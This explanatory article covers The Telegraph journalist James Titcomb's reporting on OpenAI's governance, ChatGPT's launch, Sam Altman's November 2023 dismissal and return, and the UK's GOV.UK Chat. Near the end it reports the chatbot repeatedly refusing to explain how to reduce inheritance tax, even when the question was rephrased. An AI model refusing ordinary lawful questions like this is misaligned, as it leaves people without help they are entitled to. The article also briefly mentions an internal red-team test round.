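# James Titcomb's reporting on OpenAI, Sam Altman and the November 2023 crisis

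## James Titcomb, OpenAI and the release of ChatGPT

James Titcomb is a technology journalist at The Telegraph, a British daily newspaper. He has covered OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, from London since the chatbot's release in November 2022. His coverage includes the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Titcomb and his paper have also reported on OpenAI's role in Britain, where the government built a chatbot with its technology and the company lobbied over copyright law.

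Before joining The Telegraph, Titcomb reported for City AM, a London business newspaper. He spent two years as a business reporter at The Telegraph and later served as both technology news editor and technology editor. In August 2018 he became the paper's Silicon Valley bureau chief, in charge of five reporters. Roush (2021) reported in *Titcomb, Silicon Valley bureau chief for Telegram, becoming tech editor*, a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News (the headline misnames the paper), that in June 2021 he was returning to London as technology editor. His title may have changed since then.

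Titcomb's years in California overlapped with OpenAI's change from a research charity into a business with outside investors. The resulting legal structure allowed a few directors to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

### OpenAI before November 2023

Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and several other researchers and engineers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its backers, including Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years.

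OpenAI's tax filings show that it had received only $133 million by 2021, and research costs rose much faster than the founders had foreseen. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its expenses. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had total expenses of $442 million that year. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

A year later OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while keeping its mission first. It therefore created a capped-profit subsidiary, in which investors and employees could hold stakes with limited returns. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

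The hundredfold cap on returns would limit investors only if the company succeeded on a scale that few investors ever see, so the rules about control mattered sooner. The founding charity's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its charter came before their own financial stake, and OpenAI printed this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

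OpenAI's mission concerned artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly a system that can match people across nearly all intellectual work. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explains that the board was responsible for deciding whether and when OpenAI had reached AGI. That decision would also have had commercial consequences, because a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on it.

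Microsoft was by far the largest outside investor. It put in $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion by the end of 2022, then announced a further $10 billion in January 2023. It got no board seat in return. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out the directors, who owe them a legal duty of care over their money. *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) explained that OpenAI's investors had neither protection. Karen Brenner, a specialist in law and business at New York University, told Confino that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally."

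Brenner also saw that although investors had little formal say, OpenAI could not do its work without their capital. Confino noted that Microsoft could also withhold the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on. The board had complete authority on paper, but before November 2023 nobody had tested how much of it would survive a serious dispute with its investors.

By then the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were founders who worked at the company. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a research centre on security and emerging technology. The outsiders needed one founder's vote to reach a majority of four, and with it they removed Altman on 17 November 2023. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business has been a public benefit corporation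 since October 2025, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints its directors. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

### What OpenAI released on 30 November 2022

ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. OpenAI based the first version on an existing model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. It then trained the model further to make it useful in conversation.

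OpenAI (2022) described that second round in its launch post. People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, trainers took real exchanges with the chatbot and ranked several alternative replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate program that scores replies. It then adjusted the chatbot over several rounds so that its replies scored higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

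One of OpenAI's own examples shows the effect of this. When asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, accepted the false premise and responded that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT responded that Columbus had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit.

In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and traced the problem to its training. People ranked the replies, but nothing in the process checked them against the facts. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Trainers also tended to prefer longer replies that looked thorough, which made the chatbot wordy.

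OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and few people inside the company expected much from it. According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), some employees, including people who worked on safety, did not know the launch had happened. Others bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced a million users within five days. On 5 December, Fortune (2022) reported that demand had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new sign-ups.

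Later user figures are less solid than they appear. Many accounts say that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users after two months. Willison pointed out that this figure came from SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. In a note on *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, he preferred that article's figure of more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, which came from two people with knowledge of the numbers. The lower figure, still 300 times the highest bet in the office pool, seems the better one, though it rests on two anonymous sources rather than an audited count.

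This release mattered more than earlier ones in large part because of access. The underlying model had existed for months, but in November anybody with a web browser could start talking to it, free and without instructions, and judge the result on a subject they knew. Commercial interest came quickly, and OpenAI, which in 2019 had described its work as developing new technologies and "not commercial products", changed its habits too.

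### Google, Microsoft and the race for chips

Google felt the effect first. Its search engine returns links alongside advertising, and people have less reason to look at either when a program answers their question directly. Three weeks after the launch, *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) cited reports from the New York Times and CNBC that Google's leadership had declared a "code red" and that employees had raised the matter at a company-wide meeting. A Google executive had told the New York Times that the response to such systems was make or break for the company. These reports are good evidence of alarm inside Google, but they don't show that people had stopped searching, and in December 2022 nobody could have known whether they would.

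Unlike Google, Microsoft had little to lose in search, and its investment in OpenAI gave it a way to challenge Google. On 7 February 2023 it presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that set an AI-written summary beside the usual results and included a chatbot based on OpenAI's models, which could, for instance, turn a week of planned meals into a shopping list. The Economist's *Is Google's 20-year dominance of search in peril?* described Google's profits as the prize and ChatGPT as the first broadly visible threat to them. The obvious difficulty with this argument was that a search engine needs to be right and ChatGPT often was not, a problem OpenAI had itself acknowledged in November 2022. ChatGPT was nonetheless the fifth-most-visited website in the world by October 2026, though this ranking doesn't show how much of its traffic would otherwise have gone to Google.

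In May 2024 xAI, which Musk had set up as a rival to OpenAI, raised $6 billion. Titcomb responded on X (formerly Twitter) that companies were spending billions of dollars on the same chips to build models that most people could not tell apart.

The remark makes one point about spending and another about products, and one has held up better than the other. Few disputed that developers were making progress by buying more computing power. OpenAI had given this as its original reason for taking investors' money, writing in 2019 that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computing power. If every laboratory uses the same methods and equipment, it is reasonable to expect similar results, and an investor might well wonder what the extra billions would buy.

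The second half is no longer fully accurate for the leading models in 2026. At the turn of the year, the NZ Herald ran a comparison under a headline that called ChatGPT overrated. Google's Gemini did best with images, and Anthropic's Claude did best with words and law. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported scores of 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work done through a computer's command line, and 35.4% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The Claude and Gemini models that OpenAI included for comparison scored lower on both. OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to a newer model, so the April scores may be out of date, but the results show that the models' relative strengths depend on the task.

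Titcomb's claim, however, was about what most people could notice. Few people give three chatbots the same legal question or picture and compare the results, and someone who wants a letter rewritten won't notice a gap on research-level mathematics. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, two months after that unflattering headline. They may have judged it the best, or they may have stayed with the name they knew. If most of them stayed for the name, his observation about ordinary users has held up better than test scores would suggest.

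### Altman's rise in 2023

Altman was already well known in Silicon Valley when ChatGPT appeared, and over the following year he became a public figure everywhere else. In February he gave a keynote at Microsoft's headquarters for the new Bing. In May he testified before a panel of the US Senate Judiciary Committee and suggested that AI could be at a "printing press" moment. That week an AFP profile, published in The Times of Israel as *Sam Altman*, presented him as the emerging "tech titan of the AI age". By September he was expressing surprise at his own rise, saying "I can't imagine that this would have happened to me", a remark quoted in the headline of *Even OpenAI's Sam Altman is startled by how powerful he's become* (Pringle, 2023).

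The attention Altman received in profiles and invitations had not strengthened his formal position. He was one of six directors, and the other five could outvote him. On a tour of several countries that year, he warned governments and the press about the dangers of the technology he was building and offered OpenAI's structure as part of the answer. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) describes how he portrayed that structure as a firebreak that let the directors stop him, whatever he did with Microsoft's billions. In June, five months before the board fired him, he told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important."

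## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

The board used that power on Friday 17 November 2023. Altman was in Las Vegas for the Formula One race when the directors told him by video call, at about noon California time, that he was losing his job. They gave him five to ten minutes' notice. OpenAI then announced that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications" and no longer had confidence in him as leader.

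The announcement contained no examples. Titcomb and everyone else covering the story had no other official reason for the dismissal, and the directors added very little over the next five days.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, took over as interim chief executive. Within half an hour of the call to Altman, Sutskever called Brockman and told him that the board had removed him as chair but wanted him to stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers also left. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes Brockman's statement that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened by what the board did".

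Over the weekend investors including Microsoft and Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm that was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares, pressed for Altman's return. The Verge reported on Saturday that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him back, but they missed the deadline. On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire both men, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third leader in three days. The board had reportedly approached two other technology executives. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, turned down talks that could have led to a merger of the two companies.

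Microsoft responded by hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. On Monday 20 November Nadella announced that they would be joining "together with colleagues", in a message that Computer Weekly's *OpenAI faces open revolt* quoted. In an open letter the same day, OpenAI employees told the board that it "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman.

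The number of signatories rose through the day, so published figures differ. Wired reported an early count of 490, which Slashdot repeated in *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Tiku, Verma and De Vynck of the Washington Post reported more than 700 of roughly 770 employees, citing one person familiar with the matter. The count eventually reached 745, or about 97% of the staff.

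Sutskever signed too. He had voted to dismiss Altman and defended the decision at a company meeting, but now he publicly apologised for his part in it.

The remaining directors held out for another day. Late on Monday Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president, told staff in a memo that the company was in "intense discussions" to unify them. Bloomberg saw the memo, and The Irish Times carried its report as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). A deal followed late on Tuesday 21 November. According to Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), Altman would return under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join him, and D'Angelo would stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats,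 and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

### Why the board could dismiss Altman but not replace him

OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director by written consent, with no warning and no formal meeting. D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever were four of the six directors. They voted on 16 November, the day before the announcement, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI.

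The four directors who removed Altman would have been one vote short of a majority at the start of 2023, when the board had nine members. Three other directors left that year: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* made the related point that the board had always mixed corporate and public-benefit interests, and that by November it had arguably tilted away from the corporate side.

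A majority of OpenAI's directors could choose its chief executive, but they could not make the staff work for that person. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost nobody to run it. Much of OpenAI's value lay in what its employees knew, and its models ran on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft also had a licence to the models, so a team under Altman could have continued much of the work at Microsoft.

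Employees had money at stake as well. Thrive was leading a share purchase that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and The Information reported that Altman's removal had put the deal at risk. Some people probably signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, and others because they feared for their work or their colleagues expected it, but the letter doesn't show who signed for which reason. Outside investors were asking how much of OpenAI's value would remain. The Irish Times quoted Ibrahim Ajami, head of ventures at a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund, who said he valued customers, partnerships and talent in a company, among other things, and asked, "Where does that all sit today with OpenAI?"

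According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was a defensible reading of OpenAI's rules, because the directors' duty was to the charity's purpose. But it gave employees no reason to stay, and the directors would not tell them what Altman had done wrong.

In Hagey's account, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, executives met the directors and gave them 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or the whole executive team would quit. One of those executives, Murati, had earlier taken her own doubts about Altman to board members and helped to document his behaviour. Once she and Sutskever had both signed the letter, the board no longer had the support of the two senior insiders who knew its case best. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees to feel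 strongly either way.

Microsoft wanted a seat on OpenAI's board and did not get one. It later took a non-voting observer's place, which it gave up in July 2024. Its leverage came from being able to employ everyone who left OpenAI, and would have been much weaker if the staff had accepted the board's decision. Two early verdicts therefore went further than the facts. A few days after Altman's return, Fortune (2023) described OpenAI as under Microsoft's "de-facto control", and a Scientific American opinion piece, *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, called it "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism".

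### What reporters could learn that weekend

Outlets with sources inside OpenAI had a clear advantage in following the negotiations, because they could learn things that were not in public statements. The Verge reported that the directors had provisionally agreed to resign, and Bloomberg named Taylor as a likely new director before the deal that appointed him.

Journalists in San Francisco had a much smaller advantage over those in London in finding out why Altman was dismissed. According to a long New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, Altman planned his return from his house in San Francisco with lawyers, former staff, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Lehane encouraged him to post on social media, and Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. The directors hardly spoke. So the people supplying news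 from inside included some who were trying to restore Altman, and reporters heard a good deal about that effort and little of the case against him.

Weak theories circulated because the board had not fully explained the dismissal. On 22 November, reports linked it to Q*, a secret OpenAI project that could reportedly do grade-school mathematics, and to worries about the project's safety that had supposedly reached the board. Toner did not give Q* as a reason when she explained the decision the following year.

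### Safety and commercial speed

Many people first understood the crisis as a fight about how fast to build AI. An article from the University of Edinburgh described the two camps as "boomers" and "doomers". In this view, Altman wanted to release products quickly, and the directors feared that powerful AI might threaten humanity's survival.

There was some evidence for this. Eleven days before his dismissal, Altman had announced customised versions of ChatGPT at a developer conference. He was also seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern state funds for a chip venture to compete with Nvidia, and Sutskever and his allies objected that he was using OpenAI's name unfairly. In October, Altman had reduced Sutskever's role. Six months after the crisis, TechCentral still described it as a clash between the two men over the speed of development and the steps needed to limit harm.

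Shear contradicted that account almost immediately. After taking the job, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have accepted without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Directors who wanted to stop the products would be unlikely to have supported selling them. An internal memo obtained by Axios the same weekend ruled out "malfeasance" and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in communication.

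The law firm WilmerHale came to a similar conclusion in March 2024, after the investigation Altman had accepted as part of the deal. According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". So the review cleared Altman to stay without showing that the directors had been wrong about him.

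OpenAI released no written report of the investigation, which surprised many of its employees and executives. Altman later recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this when speaking to the New Yorker. Without a report, outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed particular complaints.

### Altman's candour

Toner said little in public at first. When she left, she posted a message wishing the OpenAI team and its new board well, and Robison (2023) noticed that it did not mention Altman. In May 2024 she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in a podcast interview. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, called the interview her first extensive remarks on the subject.

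Her best-known example is that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. It may also be her weakest, since some OpenAI staff had not known about the launch either.

Her complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund was more serious. Altman had not told the board that he owned the $175 million fund, and his ownership meant that OpenAI's investors would not have shared in its profits. Altman replied that he did not benefit from it. Even if that was true, OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules depended on knowing directors' financial interests, and the board could not apply them to an arrangement it did not know about.

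Toner also said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was then preparing, but Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman had also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

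These incidents help to reconcile Toner's account with the WilmerHale review. A director could think GPT-4 was safe to release and still object to being told that a committee had approved something when it had not. Although the incidents involved safety, the complaint was that the board could not rely on what its chief executive told it.

Other complaints concerned how Altman managed people. Toner said two executives had reported "psychological abuse" to the board. According to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, they had provided evidence. The Washington Post had reported in December 2023 that complaints of abusive behaviour were a major factor in the dismissal.

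Documents from before the vote support parts of this. In an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its charitable purpose, Sutskever said that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the outside directors' request. Much of the material, he said, came from Murati. The New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled from internal messages and other documents. It alleged a "consistent pattern" of behaviour by Altman, with lying listed first. Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026) summed up the investigation as a portrait of a chronic liar. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's own summary, in *OpenAI #16*, was "No trust."

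Sutskever and Toner both had reason to justify their votes to dismiss Altman, and the memo is one-sided because it was written to persuade directors. Still, it was written before anyone needed to defend the dismissal, and its complaints match what Toner said publicly long before the memo came to light.

A dispute over Toner's board seat seems to have triggered the crisis. In October 2023 she published an academic paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot until after ChatGPT had appeared. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #12* that Altman then tried to force out a board member he disliked by lying to directors about what their colleagues had said. Altman conceded a little of this after the WilmerHale review, when he said that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the situation with more grace and care.

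Taylor replied to Toner's interview on OpenAI's behalf. He said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject and pointed to the review's findings, but he did not answer her examples one by one. Altman has also disputed parts of the later accounts or said he did not recall them. According to one account, he told Murati during the crisis that his team was looking for damaging information about her and the others responsible for his removal. Altman said he did not remember saying so.

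The 2026 exhibits in Musk's case also include an email that Altman sent to the board in October 2022, more than a year before the dismissal. In the part that Willison published, Altman noted as a general advantage that OpenAI's approach would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. The email shows that Altman told the directors plainly about a competitive motive, though it does not concern the dismissal.

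### Effective altruism

Another explanation was that the directors were influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Part of the movement gives priority to risks from advanced AI. Its reputation was poor in November 2023 because a jury had just convicted its best-known donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if the dismissal was an effective altruist coup, the board had "torched $80B of value". Fortune (2023) quoted him but said it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed.

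The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* was much surer, and linked every remaining director to effective altruism. It also quoted an OpenAI spokesman's denial that any board member was an effective altruist. Neither position is convincing. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, and McCauley sat on the board of one of the movement's British charities, so the denial was at best true in a narrow sense. But the other two votes to remove Altman came from D'Angelo and Sutskever, and Sutskever's surviving complaints are about Altman's conduct.

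The movement may have mattered more to Altman's side of the quarrel. The Wall Street Journal reported that anxiety about it had affected the board's politics for months and centred partly on Toner. If Altman saw directors with ties to the movement as a liability, that would help explain why he wanted her off the board.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive now

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. In May OpenAI set up a safety committee of three directors and six employees and gave it 90 days to assess the company's safeguards, TechCentral reported. Employees who answered to Altman could not act as a check on him. In September OpenAI turned the group into an independent board committee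 under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left it.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that its charity would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, it decided to keep the charity in control. It completed the conversion in October, replacing investors' capped returns with ordinary shares. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, then held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors owned the rest.

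The directors of the public benefit corporation now hold the power to dismiss Altman. The Foundation, which appoints those directors, can remove them, but investors still cannot. Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the directors would consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. Kolter's committee at the Foundation can stop a model's release.

The Foundation is less separate from the company than this arrangement suggests, because most of its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect. OpenAI agreed that at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the company's board. A majority of that board could still remove Altman without asking shareholders, much as four directors did in 2023. Employees can also still walk out, and they have more to protect because a 2025 funding round valued OpenAI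 at $300 billion, more than three times its valuation in the share sale that Altman's dismissal put at risk.

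## The government chatbot built on OpenAI technology

On 28 October 2023, three weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, The Telegraph reported that the British government was testing a chatbot built on the company's technology. Days later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Francis's essay on AI in public services, *Have you met CHARLIE?* (2024), credits the Telegraph article to Titcomb and M. Field under the headline "Sunak to launch AI chatbot for Britons to pay taxes and access pensions".

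The tool was GOV.UK Chat, named after the government's guidance website. The Week's *Could an AI chatbot fix your finances?* quoted the paper's description of an "experimental service" that would be the "biggest use of advanced AI" so far by Whitehall. According to a summary by the technology site Mezha.Media, the chatbot was in early testing and might open to the public if the tests succeeded. It would cover subjects such as tax, housing and immigration. It would not learn from citizens' personal data, and the government would discourage users from entering private information.

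An official document already supported much of this. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* (2023) had gone online on 25 October, three days before the story, and may have been where the reporters found the project. A passage that the blogger Swannell copied out that weekend explained that the system searched GOV.UK pages without personal data and sent the relevant ones to OpenAI with the user's question, so that OpenAI could write the answer. This confirmed the supplier and showed a limit to the promise about personal data, because any private detail that a user typed and the filters missed would go to an American company.

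The headline overstated what the tool could do. GOV.UK Chat answered questions about taxes and pensions, but nobody could use it to pay a tax bill, even when it launched in 2026. Sunak did not launch it either, since he had left office in July 2024. For taxpayers, the obvious fear was that the government would use a chatbot to steer them away from understaffed phone lines.

### How the tool answers a question

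The civil servants who built the chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant official pages and a large language model writes an answer from them. This suits tax, where thresholds change often, because the tool can use a corrected page without anyone retraining a model. Francis and Mezha.Media both described the chatbot as trained on the GOV.UK website, but the team had not trained a model, as their lead data scientist, Matthew Gregory, said in the comments under the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

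In a test described in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their "heating payment". This meant the winter fuel payment, which older people must repay if their total taxable income is above £35,000.

GOV.UK Chat does much of its work before anyone asks a question. According to *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's official record of the design, published in October 2025, the system removes pages likely to contain personal data, which leaves about 100,000 of more than 700,000 pages. It splits the remaining pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. A separate program, called an embedding model, converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.

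When the pensioner's question arrives, the software looks for patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. A pension figure of £33,000 passes this check. A language model then classifies the message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer. If the wording is ambiguous, the tool can ask the user to clarify.

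Next, the embedding model converts the question into numbers too, and the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest, so it can match "heating payment" with pages about the winter fuel payment. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the system then reorders the results to favour current and relevant types of document. The language model receives the question and the best passages, with instructions to rely only on GOV.UK guidance. Another check looks for poor quality, unsuitable language or anything amounting to personal advice in its draft answer. If the draft passes, the user sees it with links to its source pages.

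In the test, the chatbot responded, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is correct only if the pension is the person's whole taxable income. Someone who also earned £3,000 from a part-time job would have a total income of £36,000 and would have to repay the money. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but a person who read only the first line would have been misled.

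The search had evidently found the right subject, but the chatbot answered even though the user gave a pension figure and the rule depends on total income. Errors can also occur earlier, if the search misses a passage containing an exception, or later, if the model leaves out the exception or adds something that no passage supports. The official guidance is a simplified account of the law. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) pointed out that the tool does not draw on the more detailed manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority.

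### The trials and the change of supplier

The Government Digital Service had built its first prototype in July 2023, three months before the Telegraph story. Civil servants tested it in three internal rounds, including one in which colleagues tried to make it misbehave. A dozen users tried it next, and then the team invited 1,000 people to a private pilot.

In January 2024 the Government Digital Service reported that nearly 70% of users had found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, based on 157 survey responses. The team did not compare the chatbot with GOV.UK's ordinary search, so the survey could not show whether people would have done just as well without it.

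The answers "did not reach the highest level of accuracy demanded" of the site, and in a few cases the chatbot presented invented information as fact, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users also dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name, so the branding that makes people willing to use the chatbot also makes them less likely to check its answers.

The first pilot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The next, which began in November 2024, used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The UK government's *Government’s experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses* said that up to 15,000 business users could take part through links on 30 GOV.UK pages, and warned that some answers would probably be wrong. The Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) said that HMRC specialists were scoring answers for accuracy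 while the team made changes.

In that trial, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. A smaller pilot followed in the GOV.UK phone app in October 2025, with 641 people asking 2,670 questions over four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) described the two together as the government's biggest public test of generative AI. The Telegraph's phrase "biggest use of advanced AI" was generous when the tool had 1,000 invited testers, but it was fair by then.

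Measured accuracy rose from 76% to 90% during development. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of the failures were incomplete answers. The chatbot answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies just to the questions it answered, about 79% of those in scope got an accurate answer.

In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, almost exactly the satisfaction rate of 2023. The team analysed only 45 responses, so these figures could easily be ten points too high or too low. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, which may partly explain why users did not seem much happier. People were more satisfied when researchers simulated a faster chatbot.

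By the time of the app pilot, the team had replaced OpenAI's technology with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which also provided advice and engineering support. Sam Dub, the project's lead product manager, said the team had tested several models, including open-source ones, and chosen the most accurate one that ran at an acceptable speed. The published results don't show how much of the rise in accuracy came from the new model and how much from better searching and question handling. OpenAI kept other ties to the government and signed a memorandum of understanding with it in 2025.

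The change also strengthened the privacy promise of 2023. Claude runs on Amazon servers in accounts that the Government Digital Service controls, and according to its current *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, no data goes to Anthropic. The filters still catch only recognisable patterns. The consumer organisation Which? noted that users can enter details such as their salary, and that the government keeps logs for 12 months.

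### The 2026 launch and the independent tests

The government opened the chatbot to users of its app on 26 March 2026 but did not announce it until 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Tax was among the most popular subjects. The app had 563,000 registered users in May, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), so only a small fraction had tried the chatbot before the announcement.

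Tax specialists soon found mistakes. Besides the winter fuel question, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filling in a tax return. The chatbot correctly said this was below the £10,000 level at which savings income alone requires registration, and added that other circumstances might still require a return. The testers called this response comprehensive and useful.

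They then asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, and the chatbot responded that it would not. But the tax rules generally treat a gift as a sale at market value. If the owner had bought the house for £150,000 and it was now worth £250,000, the gain would be £100,000 before any costs or reliefs, even though the sister had paid nothing. A person who relied on the answer could face a large, unexpected tax bill.

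The group concluded that accuracy on tax was below the official 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller. The two findings are compatible because the official figure covers all topics. A chatbot could be accurate on driving licences and apprenticeships but less accurate on tax, where one missing fact can reverse the answer.

Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, made similar criticisms in The Times. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* recounts one of his examples, in which a person's income was due to rise by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly said they would stay eligible for tax-free childcare because no upper income limit affected them at that level. The conclusion could have been right, since the limit applies to adjusted net income above £100,000. But the person would not have learned that there was a limit, and could have lost the benefit by earning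 one more pound.

Tests by Which? found a different weakness. The chatbot refused three times to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, and refused again when the tester rephrased the question. It handled tax on rental income fairly well but left out that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. These refusals and omissions result partly from the design, since the chatbot isn't allowed to give advice and so can't tell many taxpayers everything they want to know.

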